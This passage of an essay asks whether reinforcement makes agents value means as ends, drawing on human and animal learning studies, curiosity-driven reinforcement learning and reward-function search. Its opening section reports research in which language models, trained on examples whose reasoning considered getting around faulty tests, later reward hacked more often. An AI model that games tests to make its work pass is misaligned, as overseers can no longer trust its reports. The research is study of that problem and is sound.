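The model's reasoning seems to explain this. According to an automated check, the model mentioned the tests in 50% of the honest examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32% and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the model had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test wrongly expected 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to get around the test, then wrote the correct function. Training on that example rewards the correct function, but it also makes the model more likely to think about getting around tests when nobody has asked it to.

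In ordinary reinforcement learning, reasoning that contributes nothing should tend to cancel out, like the mouse's spinning. It didn't here because an instruction had made such reasoning more common in the examples. The researchers then removed the instruction, so the model learned to reason that way by default.

This may also be why the same examples made GPT-4o hack more but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini hack less. Those two already hacked a lot, and one reader suggested that they had little to learn about considering a hack and more to learn about deciding against it. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in.

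Turner saw the experiment as a success for his view that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it. He had suggested beforehand that perfectly labelled outcomes might still produce bad behaviour. A reader objected that this view goes further than the claim that training made the written reasoning more common. That weaker claim is not very surprising, because the reasoning was part of the text the model was trained to produce. It doesn't establish that training strengthened the hidden computation that produced the text, because the update favours whatever change most easily makes the same words more likely. I think the objection is right, and the experiment mainly supports the weaker claim. Training on the answers without the reasoning would help to separate the two claims, and Azarbal agreed that this would be worth doing.

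The experiment also used supervised training on selected examples, not reinforcement learning, and covered only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal and colleagues say their procedure is almost certainly not why the leading models cheat. The change in the model looks more like a habit of thought than a new goal. But the habit did affect the model's later behavior, even though no example had rewarded it for cheating.

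In a follow-up, Azarbal and others describe putting this effect to use by doing the reverse during reinforcement learning. They generate answers with instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then train the model on those answers under instructions that are more tolerant of it. They want the model to behave well even where its instructions would let it misbehave.

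## Do animals and people acquire ends from means?

Human examples are much of the reason it is appealing to think that an AI could come to want its means for their own sake. A miser, for instance, seems to want money at first for what it buys and later for its own sake. If reinforcement often causes this change in people and animals, the mouse that collects useless keys is a simple case of something common, but if it seldom does, we need another explanation for the miser.

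### Money, the sea and the hidden payoff

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a pile of shiny pebbles, and is worth only what it will buy. But people come to associate it with everything it buys, and some end up wanting to own it more than to spend it, even as their desires for other things weaken. Mill thought that virtue could become an end in the same way, after people had practised it because it brought pleasure or protected them from pain.

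Mill also held that people desire nothing except happiness, which seems to rule out wanting money for itself. He answered that money can become part of a person's happiness, because they enjoy having it or are unhappy without it. In the *Hedonism* chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore saw a "naked and glaring contradiction" between the two claims.

If the miser keeps his money for the pleasure of having it rather than for what it can buy, the money is still a means to pleasure. It has become an end if he enjoys having it because he wants it for itself. Mill wouldn't have accepted this distinction, since he thought that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant were two names for the same fact.

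The miser may also still want money for his original reason, since it can buy things even if he never spends it. A fairer test would be whether he kept hoarding banknotes that he knew were worthless.

Psychologists call this idea functional autonomy, a term from Gordon Allport's *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, just as a grown tree no longer depends on its seed. In his examples, a sailor first goes to sea to earn a living but still longs for it after becoming a rich banker. A good workman can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when high standards cost him money. A reluctant mother first looks after her baby because she fears what the neighbours will say, but she comes to love the child and stands by it even if it grows up to be a criminal.

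In each case the original reward has gone, but another may have replaced it. The banker may miss the excitement of the sea, and the workman may enjoy his pride in his work. The mother may have an innate tendency to become attached to a child she cares for. Allport's examples are also selective, since he mentions the banker who misses the sea but not the sailors who were glad to leave it.

The psychologist William McDougall, who traced all motives to instincts, had raised an objection to this kind of theory. If practice turned means into ends, people should have the strongest drives to do what they practise most, but nobody develops a growing desire to get dressed. Allport replied that practice turns a skill into an end only while the person is still learning it. A child who is learning to walk will walk for its own sake, and a learner driver has an urge to master the car. Once the skill is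 automatic, people go back to using it for other purposes. Art and science can hold people's interest for life because nobody ever fully masters them.

This reply is a large concession, because it makes a lasting interest depend much more on the satisfaction of getting better at something than on how often the activity has led to food or praise. If that satisfaction is innate, the outside reward only introduced the person to an activity they could already enjoy.

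### Chimpanzees that work for tokens

*Token reinforcement*, a talk by Hackenberg (2018), describes how Wolfe and Cowles rewarded chimpanzees in the 1930s with poker chips that could be exchanged for food or social contact. A poker chip is useful to a chimpanzee only because it can be exchanged, so it makes a good test of whether a means can become an end.

*Captive chimpanzee foraging in a social setting* describes a later version in a zoo. In each session, staff put 150 tokens within reach of six chimpanzees, who could take as many as they liked. To exchange a token for food, a chimpanzee pushed it through the enclosure's mesh in front of one of two researchers. One researcher stood close to the tokens and gave pieces of carrot, and the other stood further away and gave grapes.

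An animal that works for tokens it can exchange for food shows only that it knows what the tokens are for. *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward* reports that some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys could even judge the combined value of several different tokens, which suggests that they were keeping track of the food. An animal that kept collecting tokens when it knew they were worthless would be better evidence that the tokens had become an end.

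If tokens are valued only because they lead to food, that value should fade once they no longer do, just as an artificial agent's value estimates fade when its reward stops. Allport accepted that simple conditioning usually works this way. A dog that salivates at a bell soon stops unless food sometimes follows. He thought people were different, but his examples were fears, such as the lifelong phobia that a single accident or battle can cause. A phobia shows that a learned response can last for decades without further reinforcement, but it doesn't show that a means has become an end.

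Tokens can also keep their value when one of the rewards they buy loses its appeal, even if they haven't become valuable in themselves. In an experiment with two children with developmental delays, letting them eat snacks beforehand reduced how hard they would work for snacks but not how hard they would work for tokens. After eating, the children chose to work for leisure items over snacks, and the researchers concluded that the tokens drew their value from more than one kind of reward. Money can buy far more kinds of reward, so a miser who has lost interest in food and clothes may still have other reasons to want it.

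### Rats that press for spoiled food

Experimenters have run a closer test with rats by making the food unattractive instead of taking it away. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard method, which Adams and Dickinson developed. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Back in its home cage, it either eats pellets until it is full or eats some and gets an injection that makes it feel sick. It then returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, so the rat can't learn anything new about the results of pressing.

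After moderate training, the rat presses less than it would for food it still wanted. It learned separately that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are no longer attractive, and it has combined the two facts. After much longer training, the rat keeps pressing for food it no longer wants.

This looks like a means that has outlasted its end, and many more repetitions were enough to produce it. Researchers call it a habit, meaning that the sight of the lever and the box triggers the pressing without any thought of the pellets. A rat that had come to value pressing for its own sake should be willing to learn a new route to a lever, whereas a rat with a habit should press only when it finds itself in front of one. The standard test can't distinguish the two because it puts the rat back in the familiar box.

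Other findings favour habit. When rats could choose between two responses during training, they stayed sensitive to the value of the food even after extensive practice. That makes sense if a habit forms only when a cue leads to the same action every time, but it is hard to see why having a second response would stop a rat from coming to value the first for its own sake. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues cite, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but the strength of their habit didn't predict how much stale popcorn they ate in a meeting room. Someone who had come to value eating popcorn for its own sake should have wanted it in both places.

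Allport's evidence from animals can be read the same way. He cited rats that went on performing a trick after they had eaten their fill, and rats that kept taking a long path to food after they had learned a shorter one, though only "for a time".

### Why people are harder to train

There is little laboratory evidence that long practice has the same effect on people, and by 2018 only one published experiment had shown it. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) trained 31 people to press keys for snacks. After eating their fill of one snack, those who had practised for three days kept pressing for it more than those who had practised for one. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to get a similar result and failed each time.

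| What people worked for | People | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock to either wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected one electrode |
| Avoiding a loud noise in either ear | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| Pictures of coins worth points | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | A "stock market crash" made some coins cost points |
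| M&Ms and corn chips | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 key presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 key presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |

None of the five experiments showed that longer training made people less flexible. The noise experiment found a slight sign of it after 48 trials, but not after 96. People mostly stopped responding when they had no reason to continue. Once they knew a wrist was safe, they responded to its signal 74% less, while their responses to the other signal hardly changed. In the last experiment, the researchers added a fast round in which people were to press only for the snack they still wanted. Out of 27 chances for each snack, people pressed about 22 times for the one they wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other.

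These results don't prove that people can't form such habits. In both snack experiments, people still pressed quite often for the snack they had eaten their fill of, though no more after three days of practice than after one. Three days may also be too short. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took between 18 and 254 days to form a new everyday habit, with an average of 66. They also suggest that people do form habits in the laboratory but can easily override them when paying attention. Tricomi's volunteers lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made overriding their habits harder.

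Later experiments have had mixed results. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) used another standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, and that test didn't reveal habits either. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports a task that produces inflexible responding within about an hour. But the researchers had to exclude about half of the participants in one version and 30% in another, and they haven't yet checked whether the task predicts habits in daily life.

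The most informative success used a game on people's phones. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* found that longer training made players less sensitive to the reward losing its value. But the most engaged players were more likely to stop when this happened, although they had practised more and won more. If reward turned pressing into an end, these players should have been the most reluctant to give it up. They seem instead to have attended more closely to what the pressing was for.

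Habits can still be very hard to break outside the laboratory. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes an experiment in which people used an if-then plan to break a response they had practised for five days, but the same method failed against smoking. Smoking isn't a clear example of a means that outlived its end, though, because nicotine keeps rewarding the smoker.

### The raccoon that wouldn't let go of its coins

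Keller and Marian Breland trained more than 6,000 animals from 38 species for zoos, shops and television. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they describe trying to teach a raccoon to put coins in a metal box for food. It quickly learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go. It would rub the coin against the inside of the box, pull it out again and hold it for several seconds. When it had to deposit two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together. This behavior got worse over time, although it only delayed the food.

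Pigs developed a similar problem with large wooden coins. At first, a pig eagerly carried each coin to a piggy bank. Over weeks or months, it began to drop the coin on the way, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually, a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins about two metres, and one pig worked so slowly that it didn't get enough to eat. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

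The raccoon looks like a miser, and both animals gave up food to handle coins that had been only a means of getting it. But nobody had rewarded them for rubbing or rooting. Raccoons rub and wash their food, perhaps to get the shell off a crayfish, and pigs root for theirs. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift", because the trained behaviour gradually gave way to the species' natural ways of getting food. The animals did have to learn that coins led to food before they treated coins like food, but instinct determined what they then did with them.

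If reinforcement alone determined what animals do, the delays should have weakened the rubbing and rooting. The Brelands concluded that trainers can't assume that an animal is a blank slate or that every action is equally easy to attach to every cue. Their observations are more direct evidence of innate influence than Miller's heritability figures, though they concern actions more than values.

Some of the Brelands' chickens came closer to what most people would call play. They had learned to pull a loop that swung a small bat and knocked a ball across a miniature baseball field, and a good hit earned them food. They worked from inside a cage and had never touched the ball. When the Brelands removed the cage to photograph the act, the chickens became wildly excited by the moving ball and chased it all over the field, pecking at it, though doing so had never earned them food. The Brelands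 don't explain this case separately, but they regard such behaviour in general as part of how a species gets its food.

### Strategies that harden into ends

Richard Ngo suggests that people start with a few early values and develop strategies for satisfying them. These strategies become fixed and lead to further strategies, which may become fixed too. He compares this to evolution. The genes for chlorophyll hardly ever change, because they are old and many later genes depend on them. This could make them look like the purpose that a plant's other genes serve. A person's deepest values might likewise be early strategies that are hard to replace because so much else now depends on them. Ngo therefore doubts that there is a sharp line between means and ends, and prefers to ask which goals have power over others and which are easiest to replace.

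One reader replied that this might be true of some values, mostly ones formed in childhood, but that it makes false predictions as a complete account. Many people never grow to love their jobs, and people often try an activity for no particular purpose and love it the first time.

Jobs are an informal but demanding test. People can spend decades practicing work that reliably earns them money, which is far more practice than any laboratory experiment could provide. If that were enough to turn a means into an end, few people would look forward to retirement. Ngo could answer that a strategy hardens into an end only when other goals come to depend on it, and that people can usually replace one job with another that pays equally well. This might explain why people don't come to love their jobs, but it can't explain why people love some activities the first time they try them, before any strategy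 has had time to harden.

Another reader defended the ordinary distinction between means and ends by noting that eating spinach for one's health depends on believing that spinach is healthy, while liking chocolate requires no such belief. But a value could start as a strategy and later stop depending on beliefs about its effects, so Ngo may be right about where some ends come from even if the distinction is fairly clear.

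### How often it happens

These studies can't show how often a means becomes an end, but it seems to happen only rarely. Every day people unlock doors, wait for buses and type passwords, and these actions reliably lead to something they want. Hardly anyone would keep doing them if they stopped working. At most, such actions become habits, like reaching for a light switch during a power cut, and people stop as soon as they notice.

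An activity that becomes a lasting end usually offers some pleasure of its own. Allport describes students who take a subject because it is compulsory and stay absorbed in it for life. Other students get the same marks for the same work and never return to the subject. Since the marks are the same, the difference may lie in what each student finds interesting. If so, reward matters mainly because it keeps people at an activity long enough to discover whether they like it. That is still important, because many pleasures are hard to discover without some practice, and a person might never have gone to sea or picked up a violin without an outside reason.

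Money fits this account least well. Mill pointed out that power and fame seem to bring some immediate pleasure, while money brings none. A true miser would therefore be good evidence that association alone can create an end, but the miser would have to hoard notes he knew were worthless, and not simply because he enjoyed collecting things.

Play doesn't have to start as a means to something else. Allport mentions the baby who keeps throwing down a spoon long after the parent has tired of picking it up. He attributed this to a reflex in which finishing an act triggers it again, and a modern reader might say that the baby enjoys it. On either account, the baby didn't first learn to throw the spoon to get food and then keep throwing it for its own sake.

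## Do curiosity, play and taste have to be built into the reward?

A machine could acquire an interest like the baby's interest in throwing spoons if its designers rewarded it for exploring or playing. It could also learn to explore because exploring helps with a task that earns reward. The two kinds of machine may behave alike as long as exploring helps with the task, but they should differ once it stops helping.

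### What would count as curiosity, play or taste

Barto identifies play by the interest or enjoyment behind it. But nobody can check whether a simulated mouse enjoys anything, so we need definitions based on what an agent does.

An agent is curious if it gives up something it wants, such as time or reward, to find out something it knows it will never use. Suppose the mouse knows it is about to leave a maze forever. If it delays opening its last chest so it can look down a side passage that it knows contains no keys or chests, it is curious.

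An agent plays if it keeps doing something, and keeps varying how it does it, when it knows that nothing depends on the result. A mouse might drop a useless key, fetch it and drop it somewhere else. Without the variation, any stuck habit would count as play, including the CoinRun agent's jumping against the wall. Curiosity ends when the agent has found out what it wanted to know, but play can go on with something familiar, as when a child goes down the same slide fifty times.

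An agent has taste if it consistently prefers some things to others that it knows are equally useful, and extends the preference to new examples. Suppose a mouse can reach a chest through either of two equally long passages, one with striped walls and one with blotchy walls. If the mouse usually takes the striped passage, whichever side that passage is on and whatever colour the stripes are, it has a simple taste in walls.

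Some animal behavior comes close to meeting the definition of curiosity. Singh, Lewis and colleagues report in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that under some conditions hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat. Rats will also cross an electrified grid to explore, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. The rats might be looking for better food, but it is harder to see what the monkeys could gain from the view.

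Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in the motives for such behaviour. Psychologists once thought that exploring became rewarding because it had so often led to food. But children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned this. A learned reward also fades when it is no longer paired with food, whereas the chance to explore keeps its appeal. Exploring does help animals survive, but an animal doesn't have to learn this before it wants to explore.

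### Reward for learning something

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, has worked since 1990 on building curiosity into machines. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes rewarding an agent whenever it finds a shorter description of what it has already observed. The agent stores its observations and keeps trying to compress them, as a computer program compresses a file. Any regularity it discovers reduces the number of bits it needs, and the reward is the number of bits saved:

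reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Both numbers refer to the same observations. In his terms, something is more beautiful to an observer the fewer bits they need to describe it, compared with other things of its kind. It is interesting while its beauty is increasing:

I(D, t) ∝ ∂B(D, t) / ∂t

Here D is what the observer is looking at, B is its beauty to that observer at time t, and I is its interestingness.

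Suppose an agent can look at three screens, each made up of 1,000 black or white dots. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Screen | Bits needed at first | After one look | After two looks | After three looks | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A pattern the agent already knows | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| A new pattern it can learn | 1,000 | 400 | 50 | 50 | 950 |

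The agent gets a reward of 600 for its first look at the new pattern, 350 for the second and nothing for the third. It can never save more bits on a screen than it needed for that screen at the start, so any one screen can reward it only for a while. To keep earning reward, it has to find or make new patterns. In Schmidhuber (2010), *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, an agent finds a new learnable pattern in every red box and noise in every blue one. To keep finding new patterns, it only has to learn to open the next unopened red box.

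Schmidhuber uses this to explain boredom. A dark room is boring because there is nothing left to learn about it, and a screen of white noise is boring because it has no patterns to learn. Similarly, people want to hear a song that is unfamiliar but has patterns they can pick up quickly, rather than one they have just heard ten times in a row or one whose rhythm and harmonies are completely strange to them. This would explain why people who have studied Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to like it more than people who haven't.

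Schmidhuber explains art and humour in the same way. An artist or comedian combines familiar things to reveal something they have in common, so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the separate parts. The audience is rewarded for noticing the connection and the artist for finding it. He also describes learning to juggle in front of a mirror when he was over 25, and seeing an idiotic grin on his face whenever he improved. His daughter grinned like that when she first stood up by herself.

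He doesn't think curiosity has to be built in if computing power is unlimited. A perfectly general learner would discover for itself that learning about the world helps it get outside reward. But this could take an enormous amount of computation, especially where outside rewards are rare, so he recommends building curiosity in from the start.

### Is beauty a short description?

The main objection to Schmidhuber's theory of beauty is that simple things are often not beautiful. A blank canvas takes fewer bits to describe than any painting. He answers by comparing only things that the observer regards as comparable, which rules out comparing a blank canvas with a portrait. But a simple cartoon of a face still takes fewer bits than a portrait by Rembrandt.

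The theory also doesn't easily explain why people love some things for years. Schmidhuber distinguishes beauty from interest, so a familiar face can remain beautiful after it has stopped being interesting. But the agent gets reward only for interest, so it has no reason to go back to a song it knows by heart, though people often do. He accepts that someone may love a song because it reminds them of their first kiss, but he sets such cases aside because the pleasure originally came from something else. Much of what people call taste may depend on associations like this.

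Schmidhuber's theory is more convincing about curiosity than about beauty. His evidence about art consists mostly of anecdotes and his own drawings, though he proposed experiments to test whether people enjoy a pattern most when their predictions are improving fastest. He also cites work from 2005 in which a related measure, how much an observation changes an observer's beliefs, explained some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier approaches. But that is evidence about what people look at, which includes many things they don't find beautiful.

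### Agents trained on curiosity alone

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on nothing but curiosity in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents got no reward for points and no signal that a game had ended. They got a reward for being wrong about what would happen next:

reward = ‖predicted features of the next screen − actual features‖²

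The features are a compressed description of the screen, which keeps irrelevant details from dominating the error. One version of the agent scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks out bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks grows more complicated during the game, so a curious agent has a reason to keep hitting the ball. Dying returns it to the start, which it can already predict, so it tries to stay alive. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a curious agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

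Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in these games because people designed them to keep offering players something new. Curiosity worked less well in some other games, where curious agents occasionally scored worse than agents that acted at random.

When the researchers had curious agents control both paddles in *Pong*, neither side had a reason to win. The rallies got longer until they reached a limit of the game software, which began cycling randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the paddles.

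The rallies look like play, since no player was rewarded for winning or even for keeping the ball in the air, but they may have been only a means of producing screens that were hard to predict. Building curiosity into the reward doesn't guarantee that the agent will value novelty, just as rewarding open chests doesn't guarantee that the mouse will value open chests. The agent might instead learn a habit of hitting balls, and keep rallying after training and reward had stopped. One could test whether the agents wanted novelty by letting them choose between a familiar rally and an unfamiliar game.

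Schmidhuber pointed out in 1991 that rewarding errors also creates a problem, because an agent can be wrong about random noise forever without learning anything. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a reward at the far end. Agents trained only on that reward never found it, while agents that also got a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. Adding a television whose channel the agent could change at random drastically slowed learning, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

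Rewarding an agent for progress instead of error should avoid this, because the agent doesn't get any better at predicting random channels. Progress is harder to measure, however, since the old and new predictions have to be compared on the same observations. The systems that Schmidhuber describes checked only part of the agent's history. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that existing rewards of this kind still have characteristic failures, but that combining some may help because their failures differ.

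A curiosity bonus can in principle help train a language model too, because it gives GRPO something to learn from when every attempt at a problem fails. Suppose eight attempts fail and the most surprising one gets a bonus of 0.1. The average reward is then 0.0125, and the surprising attempt scores 0.0875 above it, so it becomes more likely. But gibberish is surprising too, so the model might learn to produce more of it, much as the maze agent kept changing channels. Giving the bonus only to correct answers would prevent this, but it wouldn't help with problems the model never solves.

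### Searching for the best reward

In AI research, engineers normally supply the reward function, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out. For animals, evolution did this. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, imitated evolution by trying thousands of reward functions and seeing which produced the most successful agents. They measured success by a separate score, called fitness, which the agents never saw:

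best reward function = the one whose agents have the highest average fitness across environments

In the first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating raised its fitness and drinking didn't, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Each agent had to learn where the food and water were.

The best of 3,240 reward functions penalised thirst. A hungry agent got −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. Much larger penalties for thirst reduced the agent's fitness because it spent too much time drinking. The search had therefore put a means into the reward, but only in a limited amount.

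The second experiment came closer to play. The grid had two boxes, and a closed box usually held food, which escaped unless the agent ate it one step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions. In the best one, a hungry agent normally got −0.05 per step but only −0.01 just after opening a box. Agents with this reward ran back and forth opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, which agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn.

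By the definition above, this is play only if the agent would open boxes while knowing that nothing depended on it. The agent didn't know whether anything did, because it learned simple value estimates and couldn't foresee the food. But the search had made opening boxes rewarding in itself, so the agent didn't need to expect food to open them.

Singh and colleagues later added an experiment in which a simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. The bird could see a worm only when it reached it, and after it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. It planned its moves using a model of its surroundings, but the model had no memory of which corridors it had recently checked. The researchers searched for the best mixture of two rewards:

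reward = a × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last made the same move from the same place. The second term is zero for a move it made one step ago and 0.9 × b for one it last made ten steps ago. The best mixture had a = 0.147 and b = 0.989, so the reward came mostly from doing things the bird hadn't done recently. Over 10,000 steps, birds with this reward ate about 409 worms on average. Birds rewarded only for eating ate about 1, and birds that moved at random ate about 61. The birds rewarded only for eating usually got stuck because their model kept predicting food where they had found it before.

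These extra rewards helped because the agents had limited lives and limited abilities. An agent rewarded only for eating would eventually do as well as possible if it had an accurate picture of its situation and could learn for long enough in an unchanging world. The box-opening agents didn't live that long, and the birds' memory would have stayed limited however long they learned. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* likewise suggests searching for rewards when agents have short lives, face a changing environment, or must cope with many different environments.

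Marklund and colleagues showed that rewarding an agent even slightly for a means can lead it to neglect the end. The same problem arose in the search. With some reward functions, agents kept both boxes open more of the time than with the best one, but didn't stop to eat. The researchers rejected these reward functions because they selected for how much the agents ate. Designers who guess at a reward don't have this protection unless they test how the agent behaves.

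Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp boundary between rewards for play and rewards for food, because both helped agents succeed and differ only in how directly they did so. Evolution can therefore make an animal like play because play is useful, even if the animal never plays for that reason. The animal then values play as an end without having to learn to. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) describes a related experiment in which simulated robots learned skills in a "childhood phase", using rewards that had evolved because those skills later helped with other tasks.

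### A searched drive meets a shortcut

Selection can only reject rewards that cause trouble in the environments where it is run. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) searched for useful drives in small grid worlds where an agent had to find a key and open a door. Agents could get reward for seeing a new view, picking up or dropping an object, or opening or closing something. Each drive worked like a need that an event could satisfy, and some needs built up again afterward.

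One of the searches selected a reward that gave about 0.16 for the first time the agent picked something up in each attempt, 0.24 for the first drop and 0.10 for the first door or box. Repeating these events within the same attempt earned nothing. Only the need for new views came back, taking about 258 steps to refill completely. This reward might make an agent try everything once, but it gives the agent little reason to keep playing with an object.

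The drives also helped with a task that Metoyer hadn't used in the search. Agents with the reward found by the search succeeded in an average of 46% of attempts over training, compared with 0.4% for agents rewarded only for the task and 6% for agents with a simple novelty bonus. Agents with a hand-designed reward that included specific bonuses for the key and the locked door did better, at 77%.

Metoyer then gave agents with the searched reward a button that satisfied all their needs at once. On one of the original tasks, their average success fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% of agents with no extra drives. The button only slightly increased the reward they collected from their drives, from 0.59 to about 0.64 per attempt. By the end of training they pressed it on about 8% of steps, less often than an agent choosing at random. One likely reason for the drop in success is that once the button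 had satisfied their needs, picking up the key no longer earned them anything extra.

### Exploring because the task rewards it

An agent can also learn to explore without any reward for exploring. Suppose it can pull one of two levers. The left one always pays 0.5. The right one either always pays 1, with a probability of 0.3, or never pays. If the agent has N pulls left and tries the right lever once before settling on the better one, it can expect

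0.3 × N + 0.7 × 0.5 × (N − 1) = 0.65N − 0.35

If the agent never tries the right lever, it gets 0.5N. Trying it is therefore worthwhile only with three or more pulls left. An agent with a memory, like the slot-machine player in Gwern's example, could learn this from the payouts alone if it trained on many such games.

The last pull can help us tell a curious agent from one that has learned to explore only for the payout. The agent that explores only for the payout should leave the right lever alone, because it has no pulls left in which to use what it would learn. A curious agent might give up some of its payout to find out what the lever does. If an agent always tried unfamiliar levers, even on its last pull, we would still have to rule out habit, for example by checking whether it took account of the number of pulls left in its other decisions.

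Training should discourage exploration that lowers reward and never makes up for it later, provided it includes enough last pulls. If every game in training were long, an agent could learn to try each new lever once, and nothing would correct this habit when it played a shorter game. It would then keep exploring after this had stopped being useful, as the mouse kept collecting keys.

Some exploration fades without any change in the task. In the experiment with boxes, the best reward based only on eating gave agents a small penalty for every hungry step. Their estimates of each action's value started near zero, which was too high, so an action they had tried soon looked worse than one they hadn't, and they tried everything. They seemed curious only because of these overestimates, and this reason for exploring disappeared once the estimates became accurate.

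In Metoyer's runs without the shortcut, the same button had no effect. Agents pressed it on 1.4% of steps over all of training, but on only 0.004% in the last tenth. Training probably removed the action so thoroughly because every press used up a step. The agents' choices also became much less random. This is only one useless action in one simple task, but it shows how little idle experimenting may survive when it takes even a little time.

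A preference that looks like taste could also arise from a task. Schmidhuber notes that mathematicians find beauty in short proofs. A program that searches for proofs might learn to try short ones first because they succeed more often, and come to prefer them without any reward for elegance. To test this, we could give the program two proofs of the same theorem, tell it that both are correct and that nobody will use either again, and see whether it still makes any effort to keep the shorter one.

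## Would an AI trained only on tasks acquire and keep a drive to play?

An AI trained only on tasks gets no reward for playing, so it could come to value play only if something like play first helped it with a task. Exploring is the most likely candidate. An agent that opens boxes to see what is inside may do better later, and reinforcement might lead it to value exploring for its own sake. Sceptics doubt that a machine would need to explore playfully, and they expect it to lose any desire to do so once it had a more efficient way to learn.

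### Kittens and catbots

In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, Gwern starts with why animals play. A kitten trips over its own paws while pouncing on pretend prey, and an adult cat that hunted so badly would starve. Every generation has to practise and learn to hunt from scratch, because nobody can copy a skilled cat's brain into a kitten's and the cat genome can't store everything an adult cat has learned.

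A robot cat wouldn't have this problem, because once one robot has learned to hunt, its makers can copy its network's parameters into all the others. A new body may differ slightly from the old one, but a network that has trained on many varied simulated bodies can adjust to it within seconds or minutes. If that isn't enough, the makers can record what every robot does and train the shared network on all of it.

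No single robot has to be curious, either. Gwern points out that occasionally picking an action at random, a very crude way to explore, works surprisingly well when many agents share their results. A better method is posterior sampling, which gives each agent one guess about how the world works, with likelier guesses going to more agents. Suppose the mice could be in any of ten barns. Each robot assumes they are in one particular barn and searches only there. Most of the robots fail, but the makers soon know where the mice are. Some animals divide the work similarly. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) gives the example of honeybees, whose scouts explore for the other workers.

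Gwern thinks curiosity emerges only when the world is unpredictable, but not so unpredictable that knowledge is useless. The agent must also be able to remember and use what it learns, and live long enough to benefit from it.

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested some of these conditions on agents that got reward only for the task. In one game, an agent chose among three levers, each with its own chance of paying out. The game replaced the levers after 30 rounds on average. On a scale where choosing at random scores 0 and knowing the best lever scores 1, the agents scored 0.70. When the levers lasted only one round on average, there was little point in learning about them, and the agents scored 0.04. In another game, agents had to find a goal on an icy grid with holes in it. Cutting their memory to a sixteenth reduced their score from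 0.67 to about zero.

These scores measure exploration only indirectly, but they fit Gwern's account. The agents also stopped exploring once it was no longer useful. In some runs on the grid, for example, an agent found the goal early by luck and did not explore further.

Another result casts doubt on the expectation that exploring will become an end. Rentschler and Roberts trained a version of the lever agent on immediate reward alone, so learning never credited a choice for information that helped in later rounds. This version explored about as well as the others. They suggest that its estimates for the levers varied almost at random until it had enough evidence, which led it to try different ones. If they are right, an agent can explore without a motive to do so, and reinforcement would then have no such motive to turn into an end.

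Gwern makes a good case that machines don't need to play, but they might do it anyway, just as the mouse in the maze collected more keys than it needed. If the first robot cat came out of training with a love of chasing string, copying its network would pass on that love as faithfully as its skill at hunting. Whether later robots like to play therefore depends on how the first network learned, and whether its training would have left such a liking in place.

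### Investigating without enjoying it

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a capable AI would have to investigate surprises but wouldn't have to enjoy it. It could work out the value of the information instead:

value of information = expected result if it finds out first − expected result if it acts now

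If this is greater than the cost of finding out, the AI should investigate.

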